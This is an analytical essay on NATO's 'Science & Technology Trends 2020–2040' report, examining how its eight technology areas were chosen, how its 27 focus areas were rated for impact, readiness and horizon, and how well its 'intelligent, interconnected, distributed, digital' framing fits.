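# NATO's "Science &amp; Technology Trends 2020–2040" report: aims and method

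## What the report was for and how its eight technology areas were chosen

In March 2020 the Science and Technology Organization (STO), NATO's defence research body, published a forecast of the technologies it expected to change military affairs by 2040. The Office of the Chief Scientist, the STO's office at NATO headquarters in Brussels, produced the report. In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, Reding and Eaton (2020) sorted the technologies into eight areas: data, artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy, space, hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound), quantum, biotechnology and materials. They offered the report as advice, and according to a notice at the front, its contents are not the official position of NATO or of any member government.

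Most of the research the STO sponsors is done jointly by scientists from the member nations, though it also runs its own maritime laboratory in La Spezia, Italy. NATO formed the STO from two older research bodies after the 2010 Lisbon summit. An official profile, NATO's *Science and Technology Organization*, puts its active network at more than 6,000 scientists, who can draw on the expertise of over 200,000 people. The Chief Scientist chairs the STO's governing board and is also the senior science adviser to the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments make NATO's political decisions.

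The STO's 2012 charter requires it to advise the leaders of NATO and its member nations on important scientific questions. This expressly includes identifying emerging technologies and assessing how they will affect defence and security. NATO (2018) explained in its science and technology strategy that these technologies matter because they can shift the balance between armed forces and because commercial money heavily drives their development. Since NATO does not pay for most of this research, it needs other ways to learn about it.

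### Definitions and aims

NATO's name for the subject is "emerging and disruptive technologies", or EDTs. Reding and Eaton define the two adjectives separately and add a third:

- An emerging technology is one that they expect to mature between 2020 and 2040, and that either is not yet in wide use or has unclear effects on the Alliance.
- A disruptive technology is one that they expect to have a major or even revolutionary effect, in the same period, on NATO's defence, its security or the running of the organisation.
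- A convergent technology is a new combination of technologies that has a disruptive effect.

The categories overlap only partly, since a technology can mature without disrupting anything and an old one can still be very disruptive. The first two definitions also depend on what the forecasters expect, so calling something an EDT is itself a forecast. Only effects on NATO count as disruption, so an invention that transformed civilian life but did not affect the Alliance would not qualify.

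The word "either" makes the first definition broad enough to include technologies in daily use whose full effects are still uncertain. In practice, Reding and Eaton class data, AI, autonomy, space and hypersonics as mainly disruptive, because these build on long histories and their effects are either under way or five to ten years off. They class quantum, biotechnology and materials as emergent, which they place ten to twenty years away.

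The report was meant to help decision-makers think through three questions: why emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs) will matter to the Alliance, how they may develop, and what consequences to expect in the short, medium and long term. In the executive summary, the third question is slightly different: what EDTs will mean for operations and for NATO as an organisation. The report was intended to give senior leaders an overview of threats and opportunities, and staff officers some guidance for designing future concepts and capabilities. It was also meant for readers outside NATO, to start an open discussion of the risks, and so could draw only on open sources. *2020 Highlights*, the NATO Science & Technology Organization's review of the year's work, also lists opinion-makers and specialists among the intended readers.

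Reding and Eaton want to supply context for anticipating the future rather than predict it in detail, which they call "a difficult task at best, and impossible at worst". They cite some evidence that earlier studies of this sort did reasonably well over broad time horizons. They still divide the eight areas into 27 focus areas and give a year by which they expect each one to be fully mature.

### The evidence

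"Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040" relies heavily on the STO's Technology Watch Cards. A card is a short note in which one of the STO's expert panels describes a technology, judges how mature it is and comments on what it might do for the Alliance or for an adversary. The almost 100 cards were current to February 2019, so the newest were about a year old when the report came out. They are valuable because people who work in each field wrote them with military use in mind from the start.

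The weakness of the cards is their coverage, because panels write about what they know. The NATO Science & Technology Organization's *Tech Trends Report 2017* (2017), an earlier survey compiled mainly from the cards, carries a disclaimer that it is not an exhaustive list and that it concentrates on the panels' own fields and on subjects that suit international collaboration. An important technology could easily have no card if no panel happened to study it or if nations preferred to develop it alone.

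Von Kármán Horizon Scans cover fewer subjects in more depth. Over two to six months, experts and senior officers review the leading research on one topic, its outlook for the next decade, its military relevance and where investment might be worthwhile. Reding and Eaton name scans on laser weapons, quantum technologies and optical systems for 3D imaging. Of these topics, only quantum technologies is one of the report's eight areas. The scans' ten-year outlook covers half the period of the report's forecast.

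Two unclassified workshops followed in 2018. The first took place on 27 and 28 February at Neuilly-sur-Seine, outside Paris, and was attended by fifty people from 21 countries. On the first morning, experts from research bodies in Germany, Finland, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Canada described the trends their countries were watching, and members of the STO panels gave updates on the Technology Watch Cards. The participants then brainstormed about technologies that might disrupt defence within six years, in six to twenty, or later. They arranged the ideas as leaves on "trees", one for each broad category, with branches running from the near term to the long term. After some pruning and swapping between trees, everyone voted for the branches with the greatest potential impact. Small groups refined the trees with the most votes, and ten remained.

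The workshop was a good way to collect ideas from many countries quickly, but a weaker way to rank them, since the vote recorded what fifty people thought after two days in the same room. It was also not independent of the other evidence, because the organisers presented the cards and the national trend lists as inspiration for the brainstorming. Any agreement between the workshop and the cards is therefore partly due to the cards' influence.

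The second workshop was for military personnel to say how armed forces might use the technologies. Reding and Eaton credit the ten areas to both workshops, but according to NATO's account, all ten were in place by the end of the first. If NATO's account is right, the military participants mostly commented on a list that others had already drawn up.

The STO can see what member and partner nations are working on, and Reding and Eaton also used a handful of published national research programmes to learn what those governments hoped to achieve. A research budget is stronger evidence of belief in a technology than a vote at a workshop because it commits money. But budgets also reflect hopes, and governments copy one another's priorities.

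The report drew some of its military context from earlier NATO studies. The *Framework for Future Alliance Operations* (2018) lists fifteen kinds of instability that might lead the Alliance to use force, from conventional war to pandemic disease, and forecasters can test a technology against them. According to Reding and Eaton, a 2015 survey by Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command that prepares the Alliance's forces for the future, found significant incremental change across a broad range of fields but no notably radical or disruptive technologies. Four years later, NATO's ministers approved a list of seven disruptive technologies.

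The last source was the open literature. The report singles out more than twenty surveys of technology trends, about half of them civilian, along with studies of the future security environment. These probably helped most with commercial technology, where NATO has no inside knowledge. But forecasters read each other's work, so ten surveys that name the same technology may reflect far fewer than ten independent judgements.

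Reding and Eaton state that they based the work strictly on trends in the open literature, a global view of progress and reasoning by experts. That leaves out whatever governments keep secret, which matters more for some technologies than for others. Companies and universities publish a great deal about AI, so an open forecast of AI may not miss much. A forecast of hypersonic weapons may miss more. Wilton Park's *Full working group findings and recommendations* (2023), from a conference on future war, gives them as an example of a technology that industry will not develop for defence without military funding. The military often classifies the results of work it funds, so the published record may lag well behind. The workshops had the same limit, because an official who knew of a secret programme could not have mentioned it. Using open sources does allow readers outside NATO to check the references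 and dispute the conclusions.

### From twelve areas to eight

The authors then used this material to assess whether each candidate could become real within 20 years without prohibitive cost. They also considered whether it would seriously challenge Allied forces, for instance by threatening their survival or their command and intelligence systems, and whether it would significantly affect the Alliance's capabilities or planning decisions.

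The first test is a filter. The other two overlap, because nearly anything that threatens the survival of Allied forces will also change what NATO plans for. Reding and Eaton set no thresholds for the tests and do not say whether a candidate had to pass all three. Two careful people could apply them to the same evidence and produce different lists, and the lists did change a good deal over three years. The table pairs entries by subject, sometimes loosely.

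| STO survey, 2017 (twelve areas) | Workshops, 2018 (ten) | Defence ministers, October 2019 (seven) | Forecast, March 2020 (eight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Analytics; Everywhere Computing; Sensors Are Everywhere | Computing Superiority; Assured Connectivity; Sensors | Data | Data |
| Artificial Intelligence | Applications of Artificial Intelligence | AI | AI |
| Unmanned Air Vehicles | Autonomous Systems and Countermeasures | Autonomy | Autonomy |
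| – | Space | Space | Space |
| Hypersonic Vehicles | New Weapons | Hypersonics | Hypersonics |
| – | – | Quantum | Quantum |
| Soldier Systems | Human Capability Enhancement | Biotechnology | Biotechnology |
| Additive Manufacturing; Advanced Materials | Manufacturing; Energy | – | Materials |
| Social Media; Mixed Reality; Electromagnetic Dominance | – | – | – |

Much of the change came from merging areas. "Data" combined the previously separate entries for sensors, connectivity and analytics. Quantum is the surprising addition, since neither earlier list has it as an area, although the STO had done a horizon scan on it and the 2017 survey mentions quantum encryption under Everywhere Computing. Electromagnetic dominance (control of the radio spectrum, including jamming) no longer has its own entry. The workshop participants had also marked ethics, culture and the environment as important.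 These are not technologies and did not become areas, though Reding and Eaton return to ethics, law and policy as limits on what the Alliance can use.

The expected timing also changed. In 2017 the STO put AI and hypersonic vehicles among the technologies whose disruption would peak more than 20 years later, and additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, among those that would peak within six. By 2020 AI and hypersonics were in the fast group, and materials, which includes 3D printing, was in the slow one. The comparison is inexact because the STO dated the peak of disruption in 2017, while Reding and Eaton dated its arrival, and because materials is a much broader category than 3D printing. The STO also warned in 2017 that one discovery could turn 20 years into two, or an obstacle could do the reverse. Even so, the swap probably reflects a change in expert opinion, since the technologies themselves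 are unlikely to have changed places in under three years.

Energy appeared on several earlier lists but did not become one of the report's eight technology areas. ACT's 2015 survey named it as one of six notable technologies. It was one of the ten workshop areas in 2018, and "Power & Energy" was one of the ten standing priority areas for STO research. The ministers' later list of seven did not include it. In the 2020 report, it is a focus area under materials, alongside additive manufacturing and novel materials.

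Materials is a reasonable category for batteries but a less obvious one for the rest of energy research. When Reding and Eaton match their focus areas to the STO's research targets, they place energy storage under materials, and renewable sources under both materials and human augmentation, which is part of biotechnology. They place propulsion and energy efficiency under space and hypersonics. Energy research is therefore spread across four of the eight areas, but a minister reading the list would not know it was included. By October 2023 the Wilton Park group counted energy and propulsion as a separate EDT, and NATO's own list has since changed too.

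### The ministers' list

After a defence ministers' meeting in the summer of 2019, ACT, the STO and NATO's International Staff had what Reding and Eaton call a "vigorous debate" about EDTs. On 1 October General André Lanata, who commanded ACT, hosted the North Atlantic Council and NATO's senior military committee in Genval, Belgium, to discuss disruptive technologies, as NATO reported that day. That month the defence ministers approved an EDT roadmap with seven technology areas. According to a NATO (2019) brochure on the Alliance's recent reforms, the roadmap was meant to structure work across the key areas and let member nations consider what the technologies meant for deterrence, military capabilities, legal and ethical norms and arms control.

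The public record contains little about who put what on the list. NATO's (2019) summary of the ministers' meeting that ended on 25 October covers Syria, Afghanistan, military spending and 5G but does not mention the roadmap. The German Marshall Fund's *Innovation as Adaptation*, a 2021 brief by the analyst Simona Soare, credits ACT with first developing it. Reding and Eaton describe a three-way argument in which their own organisation took part.

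The report says its work "informed, and was in turn informed by" the roadmap. It used its own evidence to select the areas most likely to disrupt NATO, and later consolidated that selection with the ministers' list. Seven of its eight areas match the ministers' seven, but this is no evidence that either list is right, because the STO was involved in both the report and the roadmap. So was ACT, which had supported the workshops.

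It would have been useful to see the selection as it stood before the merger. The nearest substitute is the workshops' list of ten, which differs considerably from the ministers' seven. Energy and manufacturing were dropped, quantum was added, and "new weapons" was narrowed to hypersonics. Some of these changes may well reflect better evidence, since the workshops were only one source among several, and some may reflect what ministers were ready to sign.

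Materials is the one visible departure from the ministers' list. Reding and Eaton added it on the strength of the STO's own foresight work. They argue that the field contains both mature technologies that are growing more disruptive, such as 3D printing, and emergent ones, such as nanotechnology and the biological manufacture of materials. The addition shows that they could go beyond the ministers. But materials or manufacturing had been on every earlier NATO list they discuss, back to 2015, so it is more surprising that the ministers left it out than that Reding and Eaton added it. Adding an area was also a much easier way for an office at NATO headquarters to disagree with ministers than dropping one of the seven they had approved five months earlier.

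The shared list had the advantage that ministers already used its headings, so the assessment could feed straight into their decisions. It probably also brought the report more readers with the power to act on it than eight new headings would have. In 2020 NATO set up an Innovation Board to carry out the roadmap, and by mid-2021, according to the German Marshall Fund, the board had presented white papers on all the priority areas. The NATO Science & Technology Organization (STO) reported that it had shaped its own programmes around the EDTs, and that almost half of its more than 340 activities related to them. That share may overstate the list's influence, because the STO had been working on these subjects for years, and headings as broad as "data" and "autonomy" will cover a lot of research that would have happened anyway.

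The forecast cannot serve as a check on the roadmap. An assessment by the Alliance's own scientists would normally be the place to discover anything important the ministers had overlooked in 2019, but those scientists had helped to write the list and then organised their findings around it. A wrong choice of headings would therefore tend to persist, because research programmes, white papers and later forecasts would all follow it.

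In October 2023, the technology group at the Wilton Park conference judged NATO's list, as it then stood, to be "about right" and well founded, noting that NATO had reached it through research, internal debate and policy development. The group included people from government and the private sector, so its opinion has some value. But this was a friendly review. A former NATO assistant secretary general chaired the group, his former deputy was co-chair, and Wilton Park designed the conference to complement the work of NATO's Chief Scientist (Wilton Park, 2023).

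Reding and Eaton present their eight areas as one of many groupings in the literature and, like all of them, a simplification, but one that "has proven useful" for their purposes. CNTR Monitor, an arms control publication, notes that there is no consensus on which military technologies count as emerging, with the European Defence Agency naming six and NATO, by then, nine. The eight areas also overlap within the forecast. Working with machines is a focus area under both AI and autonomy, in slightly different words. Communications come up under data and quantum, and sensors under data, space and quantum, though the workshop participants had treated sensors as one subject.

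## How each technology was rated

The eight areas are too broad for a single rating each. Quantum technology, for example, includes navigation instruments that Reding and Eaton expected to mature by 2025 and sensors that they did not expect until 2040. They therefore divided each area into two to four focus areas, 27 in all, which they define as parts of an EDT suitable for focused research.

"Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040" uses six kinds of rating. Four apply to each focus area: impact (how much it would improve military performance), attention (where it stands in the cycle of public enthusiasm and disappointment), technology readiness level or TRL (how mature it is now), and horizon (the year by which it should be fully mature). The other two, relevance to NATO's capabilities and relevance to domains of research, apply to a whole area.

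### Impact

The impact scale has three grades:

- Moderate: performance improves by 10–50%.
- High: performance improves by 50–100%.
- Revolutionary: performance improves by more than 100%, or forces can do something that people had thought impractical or impossible.

Performance can mean speed, range, accuracy, lethality, survivability, affordability or any other characteristic that defines a capability.

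The scale comes from Michael O'Hanlon's *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (Brookings Institution, 2018), which sorted nearly 40 kinds of military technology by how fast he expected them to improve. He defined a moderate advance as a few percent, or at most about 20%, and a high one as perhaps 50 to 100%. He reserved "revolutionary" for technologies that would let forces do important battlefield tasks they cannot now attempt. He called the terms subjective and somewhat imprecise, and Reding and Eaton repeat the warning almost word for word.

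The NATO report also changed O'Hanlon's scale in two places. It set moderate at 10–50%, which closed a gap, since O'Hanlon had no grade for an improvement of, say, 35%. It also added "greater than 100%" to the top grade, which matters more. A revolution in O'Hanlon's sense makes old weapons and tactics obsolete. Under the NATO version, a radio with slightly more than twice the range of its predecessor would also count, even if soldiers used it as before.

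Reding and Eaton gave the top grade to seven of 27 technologies, whereas O'Hanlon, in a book published in 2000, gave it to two of 29. Reding and Eaton's easier definition of the grade may explain some of the difference, but selection probably explains more. They rated only technologies already chosen as likely disruptors, while O'Hanlon surveyed a wider range that included armour and jet engines.

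The three grades date from that book, so they have a limited track record. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon reviewed his predictions and concluded that he had been right to put computer hardware and software in the top grade but should have added robotics. He found it harder to predict what armed forces would do with new technology than to predict the technology. His review is modest support for the NATO ratings at best, because he was assessing his own forecasts and NATO then changed the thresholds.

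Reding and Eaton also do not say what baseline the percentages are measured against. They rated hypersonic technology "high". Compared with a subsonic cruise missile, a hypersonic one would be revolutionary on speed alone, because it flies more than five times as fast, but ballistic missiles reach similar speeds.

The moderate impact rating for quantum sensors is harder to understand. "Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040" defines moderate as an improvement of no more than 50%, yet it says these sensors will be "many times more sensitive than current systems" and could make stealth technology obsolete. Their late arrival date, 2040, doesn't seem to explain the rating, since novel materials have the same date and a "high" rating.

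### Attention

The attention rating is meant to help planners avoid buying into a technology because it is fashionable, or dropping it because it no longer is. It builds on the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner uses to describe how expectations of a new technology rise, collapse and partly recover. Reding and Eaton use five categories:

1. Trigger: a promising early result attracts publicity, but no viable product exists.
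2. Expectation: publicity grows, success stories appear alongside many failures, and interest peaks.
3. Disillusionment: the limits become clear, interest falls and some developers give up. Investment continues only where there is still progress to show.
4. Enlightenment: people learn where the technology is useful, and better products follow.
5. Productivity: the technology enters mainstream use.

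Most technologies never complete the cycle, and some drop out for years before a new discovery revives them.

Reding and Eaton concede that it is hard to say exactly where a technology sits on the hype cycle, and that the curve tracks hype rather than something measurable, such as attention. They responded by giving up exact positions and using only broad categories, which are Gartner's five phases with shorter names. This removes some false precision but keeps the underlying theory that successful technologies go through these phases in this order.

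For a measurable indicator, the report uses Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term relative to its peak, set at 100. The report plots worldwide searches from 2004 to 2020 as a 12-month moving average, so that one week of headlines does not look like a lasting change. The resulting curves differ in shape from Gartner's. According to the report, this is because search counts include both good and bad attention, while Gartner's curve is a more idealised and subjective picture of expectations, though it describes both as useful.

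The search data could not have settled many of the ratings, because the plots cover ten terms, such as "big data", "graphene" and "space technology", or roughly one per technology area. They don't show how much attention space operations or medical countermeasures were getting. Gartner's charts are for a general business audience and are unlikely to help much with rating defences against hypersonic missiles. Reding and Eaton also drew on other forecasts and on the STO's own technology watch, and they give no rule for combining all these sources to choose a category.

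"Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040" placed 12 focus areas in the first category, ten in the second, three in the third and two in the fourth. None had reached the last category.

### Readiness and horizon

NASA devised technology readiness levels (TRLs) to track how far a technology has come from an idea to working equipment. At TRL 1, scientists have observed the basic principles, and at TRL 3 they have shown by experiment that the concept can work. Components work in a laboratory at TRL 4 and in a realistic environment at TRL 5. TRL 6 requires a model or prototype that works in a realistic environment, and TRL 9 requires a complete system proven on real missions. Reding and Eaton kept NASA's wording, so their TRL 7 requires a prototype demonstration in space. 3D printing is the only focus area they put at that level.

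"Science & Technology Trends 2020–2040" took its technology readiness levels (TRLs) mainly from the STO's technology watch, supplemented by other forecasts and published TRL calculators. TRL is the most clearly defined of the six ratings, but a single number is still a coarse summary of a whole focus area. For example, the appendix on space puts the technologies needed for small military satellites anywhere from TRL 3 to TRL 9, while the summary table gives space platforms a single rating of 6.

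Reding and Eaton also do not make clear whose technology they were rating. They put hypersonic platforms at TRL 5, meaning components tested in realistic conditions, but they also report that Russia and China had begun limited fielding of hypersonic weapons, while noting that the true status of these weapons was open to debate. They rate 3D printing at TRL 7, although they report that about two-thirds of American manufacturers had already adopted it. The ratings make more sense as measures of what NATO's own forces could field, but Reding and Eaton do not say they meant this.

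Reding and Eaton devote a short section to each of the six ratings except the horizon, which a planner would probably look at first. They do not say whether "fully mature" means TRL 9, or how they arrived at the years, all of which are multiples of five. Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends*, a later account of NATO's work on EDTs, says the scientist's job is to give a "best estimate" of when each capability will mature. The dates in the 2020 report are probably best estimates too.

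### Relevance

The two relevance ratings use a colour-coded scale of low, medium and high. The first covers NATO's seven top-level operational capabilities: prepare, project, engage, sustain, protect, inform and C3 (consultation, command and control). The second shows how relevant research on an area is to NATO in the human, information and physical domains.

Reding and Eaton call the capability rating subjective and preliminary. On both scales, "medium" can mean either moderate relevance overall or significant relevance to a limited subset, and someone deciding where to spend money would need to know which. The ratings also apply to whole areas, so they lose the detail that the focus areas were supposed to provide.

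### The AI ratings

| AI focus area | Horizon | TRL | Attention | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms | 2030 | 4 | Expectation | Revolutionary |
| Applied AI | 2030 | 6 | Expectation | Revolutionary |
| Human-machine symbiosis | 2035 | 4 | Trigger | High |

"Advanced algorithms" covers research into better and more general learning methods. Applied AI applies these methods to defence problems such as cyber defence, electronic warfare and training. In human-machine symbiosis, people and AI systems work together as trusted partners. The first row means that better algorithms were working in the laboratory and publicity was growing, and that by 2030 the algorithms should be mature enough to more than double some aspect of military performance or make a new task possible.

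In their appendix on AI, Reding and Eaton describe four obstacles:

- Many algorithms depend on large, carefully prepared sets of training data. Poor data makes them unreliable, and an enemy could plant false data on purpose.
- The systems are brittle. They can fail in conditions that differ from their training, and small deliberate changes to an input can produce a wrong recommendation.
- Users need to know why a system recommends something. Companies may resist explaining, because an explanation could expose their intellectual property.
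- Member nations have different standards for verifying, validating and accrediting AI systems, along with different rules on data and different levels of trust. One ally might be unwilling to rely on a system that another had approved.

Eight focus areas are at TRL 6. Reding and Eaton expected six of them to mature by 2025 and the other two, including applied AI, by 2030. Disagreement over testing may explain the five extra years for AI, since it would delay the use of AI in joint operations even if the technology were ready. The late date for symbiosis also makes sense, because it requires machines that can follow speech and non-verbal cues, ask questions and explain their reasoning.

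But the obstacles only show why AI would take time, and they are about as consistent with 2028 or 2035 as with 2030. The appendix also contains evidence for later dates. Reding and Eaton mention early signs that AI research was reaching a plateau, and say that several authors worried that another "AI winter", a period of slow growth and disappointment, was coming. A forecaster who took those signs more seriously could have set all three dates later without contradicting anything else in the appendix.

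### All 27 focus areas

The table sorts the focus areas by horizon. The letter shows the impact (R for revolutionary, H for high, M for moderate) and the number shows the technology readiness level (TRL).

| Area | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Advanced analytics (R4); advanced decision making (R6) | Communications (H6); sensors (H4) | – | – |
| AI | – | Advanced algorithms (R4); applied AI (R6) | Human-machine symbiosis (H4) | – |
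| Autonomy | Autonomous systems (R6); countermeasures (H5) | Human-machine teaming (R4); autonomous behaviour (H4) | – | – |
| Space | Platforms (M6) | Operations (M5) | Sensors (H3) | – |
| Hypersonics | Platforms and propulsion (H5) | Countermeasures (H3) | – | – |
| Quantum | Precision navigation (H6) | Communication (H5) | Information science (R4) | Sensors (M3) |
| Biotechnology | Bioinformatics (M6); synthetic biology (H6) | Human augmentation (H5); medical countermeasures (H4) | – | – |
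| Materials | Additive manufacturing (M7) | Energy storage (M5) | – | Novel materials (H2) |

The report rates seven focus areas as revolutionary, 14 as high and six as moderate. Ten have a horizon of 2025, 12 of 2030, three of 2035 and two of 2040. Six of the seven revolutionary areas are in data, AI and autonomy, and the seventh is quantum information science, which includes quantum computing.

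### Do the ratings agree with one another?

More mature technologies tend to have earlier dates. The average horizon is 2035 for focus areas at TRL 3, about 2031 at TRL 4, 2028 at TRL 5 and 2026 at TRL 6. But dates vary widely within a level, from 2025 to 2035 at TRL 4, and hypersonic countermeasures at TRL 3 have the same date as applied AI at TRL 6. So Reding and Eaton used judgement to set the dates rather than calculating them from readiness. That is reasonable, since some technologies attract more money or face harder physics than others, but it means the reliability of each date depends on the reasoning behind it.

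Some of the judgements are hard to reconcile. Advanced analytics and advanced algorithms have the same impact, attention and TRL, but the horizon is 2025 for analytics and 2030 for algorithms. Reding and Eaton define advanced analytics as including AI methods, so they seem to expect analytics to mature five years before one of its components.

Human-machine symbiosis, listed under AI, and human-machine teaming, listed under autonomy, are an even closer pair. Reding and Eaton match both to the same three STO research targets and place both at TRL 4 and in the "trigger" category. Yet they rate teaming's impact as revolutionary and expect it in 2030, while they rate symbiosis's impact as high and expect it in 2035. There may be a real distinction that they don't explain, but it seems more likely that the ratings came from different expert sources and that nobody compared them.

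Synthetic biology, the engineering of new or modified organisms, has a TRL of 6 and a horizon of 2025, but in the appendix on biotechnology Reding and Eaton call its future contributions "currently quite speculative" and write that many technical barriers remain. Quantum sensors as a group have a TRL of 3 and a horizon of 2040, but in the appendix on space they put quantum gravity sensors as high as TRL 5 and suggest that these could reach TRL 9 within 5 to 15 years, or by 2035 at the latest. This is less of a contradiction, because the group also includes slower-developing technologies such as quantum radar.

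The biggest mismatch is between the ratings and Reding and Eaton's summary, which puts the effects of the emergent areas (quantum, biotechnology and materials) later than those of the five disruptive ones. Four of the 11 emergent focus areas (precision navigation, bioinformatics, synthetic biology and additive manufacturing) have a horizon of 2025, about the same share as in the disruptive group (six of 16). The average horizon is about 2029 for the disruptive group and 2030 for the emergent one. The emergent technologies have a slightly higher average TRL (4.8 against 4.7), although these averages are only a rough guide because TRL steps are not equal in size.

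One possible defence of the labels "disruptive" and "emergent" is that a technology can mature years before it changes how armed forces fight. The summary says the emergent areas need 10 to 20 years before their disruptive effects are "fully felt", but the disruptive areas need only have a "significant" effect, which is a lower standard. If both groups were held to the same standard, much of the difference between them might disappear. The ratings of the focus areas are a better guide than the two labels to what to prepare for first.

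The tables contain no probabilities or ranges, even where Reding and Eaton had a range. In the quantum appendix they cite experts who thought a general-purpose quantum computer might take 15 to 50 years, which from 2020 means 2035 to 2070. The table gives 2035, the earliest year in that range, for quantum information science. The date is defensible because the focus area also covers simpler machines that could arrive sooner, but a planner who saw only the table would not learn that a general-purpose machine might come decades later.

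The impact ratings seem to describe what would happen if a technology succeeded. Reding and Eaton rate quantum information science as revolutionary, even though they write that engineering difficulties may make general-purpose quantum computers impractical over the period. Without a probability of success, readers can't tell whether a revolutionary technology that is unlikely to succeed deserves more money than a moderate improvement that is almost certain to arrive.

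## How the findings were framed and published

Reding and Eaton used their executive summary to give a simpler picture of military technology over the next 20 years, since few senior readers would want to study 27 rows of ratings. They expected many of the key technologies to be intelligent, interconnected, distributed and digital, or I2D2 for short.

### The four characteristics

- Intelligent: AI, analysis and decision-making are built into the technology. An autonomous vehicle or software agent, for example, can make some decisions by itself.
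- Interconnected: the technology exploits the links between sensors, organisations, people and machines. One example is trusted communications, where new encryption methods or a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls) help people rely on the information they exchange.
- Distributed: sensing, storage and computing happen in many places rather than at one centre. With edge computing, a drone can analyse its own pictures instead of sending them all to a headquarters.
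- Digital: the human, physical and information worlds blend. A digital twin is a computer model linked to a real object, often almost in real time, so that engineers can experiment on the model and predict how the object will behave.

Reding and Eaton then put the characteristics into pairs and drew a military trend from each pair.

| Pair | Military trend | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent + distributed | Autonomous systems and agents | Machines move beyond fixed rules and direct human control. Software agents speed up decisions so much that people need new ways of working with them. |
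| Interconnected + digital | Battle networks | Forces depend so heavily on their networks that the networks become targets. Attacks may begin long before a conflict and hit logistics or finance. |
| Interconnected + distributed | Expanding domains | Operations spread into space, cyberspace and the wider information sphere. Forces seek superiority in each, which is expensive. |
| Intelligent + digital | Precision warfare | Cheap precision weapons and swarms threaten large, costly equipment, while reliance on digital systems creates new weaknesses. |

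Four characteristics allow six pairs, but Reding and Eaton use only four pairs and do not explain why. The two missing pairs would describe ideas that appear elsewhere in the forecast. Distributed and digital together would describe a unit in the field that prints spare parts from a computer file, and intelligent and interconnected would describe a network that AI agents run and defend. Each characteristic occurs in exactly two of the chosen pairs, so they may have been chosen partly because they make a neat diagram. Reding and Eaton credit the trends to a 2020 work by J. Thomas, *Implications of Technological Trends for NATO's Defense Posture*, but their bibliography gives no publisher or link for it, which makes the reasoning hard to check.

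The trends also follow only loosely from their pairs. Swarms and edge processing, for instance, are good examples of distributed technology but appear under precision warfare. The pairs are a convenient way to arrange four plausible trends, but weak evidence for any of them.

### Where the framing came from

Reding and Eaton write that I2D2 builds on trend reports by Gartner, the consulting firm Deloitte and the futurist Amy Webb. They do not say what they took from each, but most of it seems to have come from Gartner, which created the hype cycle.

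Gartner (2018) organised its ten top technology trends for 2019 around the "Intelligent Digital Mesh". Information Age's *The top 10 strategic technology trends for 2019, according to Gartner* explains that "mesh" meant the connections between a growing set of people, businesses, devices, content and services. Reding and Eaton's "interconnected" means much the same, and they offer "mesh" as another word for the network. Gartner used "digital" to mean a blend of the virtual and real worlds, which is close to Reding and Eaton's blend of the human, physical and information domains. On "intelligent", RCR Wireless' *2019 tech trends* quotes Gartner's David Cearley as saying that AI was "in virtually every existing technology", and Reding and Eaton similarly wrote of AI "across the technological spectrum".

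Seven of the 11 sub-headings that Reding and Eaton list under the four characteristics also have a close counterpart among Gartner's ten trends.

| Reding and Eaton's sub-heading | Gartner's trend |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomous things |
| Knowledge analytics | Augmented analytics |
| Trusted communications | Blockchain |
| Synergistic systems | Smart spaces |
| Edge computing | Empowered edge |
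| Digital twin | Digital twins |
| Synthetic realities | Immersive experience |

Three of the four unmatched sub-headings come under "distributed": ubiquitous sensing, decentralised production and democratised science. The fourth, "humanistic intelligence", concerns people and machines working together. Gartner's scheme was therefore very probably the model, with "mesh" renamed and "distributed" added.

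The influence of the other two sources is harder to see. Deloitte's *Tech Trends 2018* has chapters on blockchain and "digital reality", a label close to one in the I2D2 diagram, but it does not group its trends similarly. Its main theme, that companies gain more from technologies that work together than from separate projects, is closer to Reding and Eaton's later discussion of combinations. Webb's report, the Future Today Institute's *2019 Tech Trends Report*, covers 315 trends sorted by field and industry, which is enough to support almost any grouping.

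Reding and Eaton quote General Sir Richard Barrons, a former head of Britain's Joint Forces Command, who expected military transformation to consist largely of adapting civilian technology quickly. If he was right, Gartner's list, written for companies, is a sensible place to start. But Gartner chose trends that were already coming into wider use or would reach a tipping point within five years. Reding and Eaton applied its scheme to a 20-year period and to technologies that few companies buy.

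### How well the framing fits

In the main text, Reding and Eaton describe the technologies as "all in some way shape or form" intelligent, interconnected, distributed and digital. Their claim in the summary, that this is true of "many" of the technologies, is easier to defend.

Data and AI fit almost by definition, and autonomy fits nearly as well. Space fits in part, because large groups of small satellites are distributed and interconnected. Quantum technology fits under trusted communications through quantum key distribution, which uses quantum physics to share encryption keys.

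Hypersonics is a much poorer fit. The discussion of I2D2 uses it as an example of how digital data can improve design, since engineers can test new weapons in detailed computer models of airflow. But that example is about the engineers' tools. A hypersonic missile is dangerous because it is fast and hard to intercept, regardless of how it was designed.

Materials have the same problem. Decentralised production includes AI-assisted design and 3D printing, which are digital enough, but a heat-resistant coating itself has none of the four characteristics. If using digital design tools were enough to qualify a technology, nearly everything a modern factory makes would qualify, and the description would no longer separate important technologies from unimportant ones.

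Reding and Eaton did not rate the focus areas against the four characteristics, so there are no scores to test the claim against. I2D2 works best as a summary of data, AI and autonomy, which received six of the seven "revolutionary" ratings. It would be a poor checklist for investment, because a planner using it could easily overlook better batteries or stronger alloys.

### The six combinations

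Reding and Eaton expected most disruption to come from technologies working together. Their eight areas could form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and they picked out six combinations as potentially the most disruptive:

- Data, AI and autonomy: cheap sensors and autonomous machines produce more data than people can analyse by current methods, and AI helps turn it into faster and better decisions. Reding and Eaton expected this combination to have the largest effect over the next ten years.
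- Data, AI and biotechnology: AI helps to design drugs, genetic modifications and living sensors. Falling costs make this more practical. They put the price of reading a human genome at about $1,000, against $3 billion for the original project.
- Data, AI and materials: AI helps to find materials with unusual properties, and 3D printing lets forces make customised products close to where they need them.
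- Data and quantum: over 15 to 20 years, quantum sensors collect more information, while quantum computers speed up simulation and possibly AI itself.
- Space and quantum: satellites carry smaller, more sensitive sensors that use less power, and quantum key distribution protects communications across the world.
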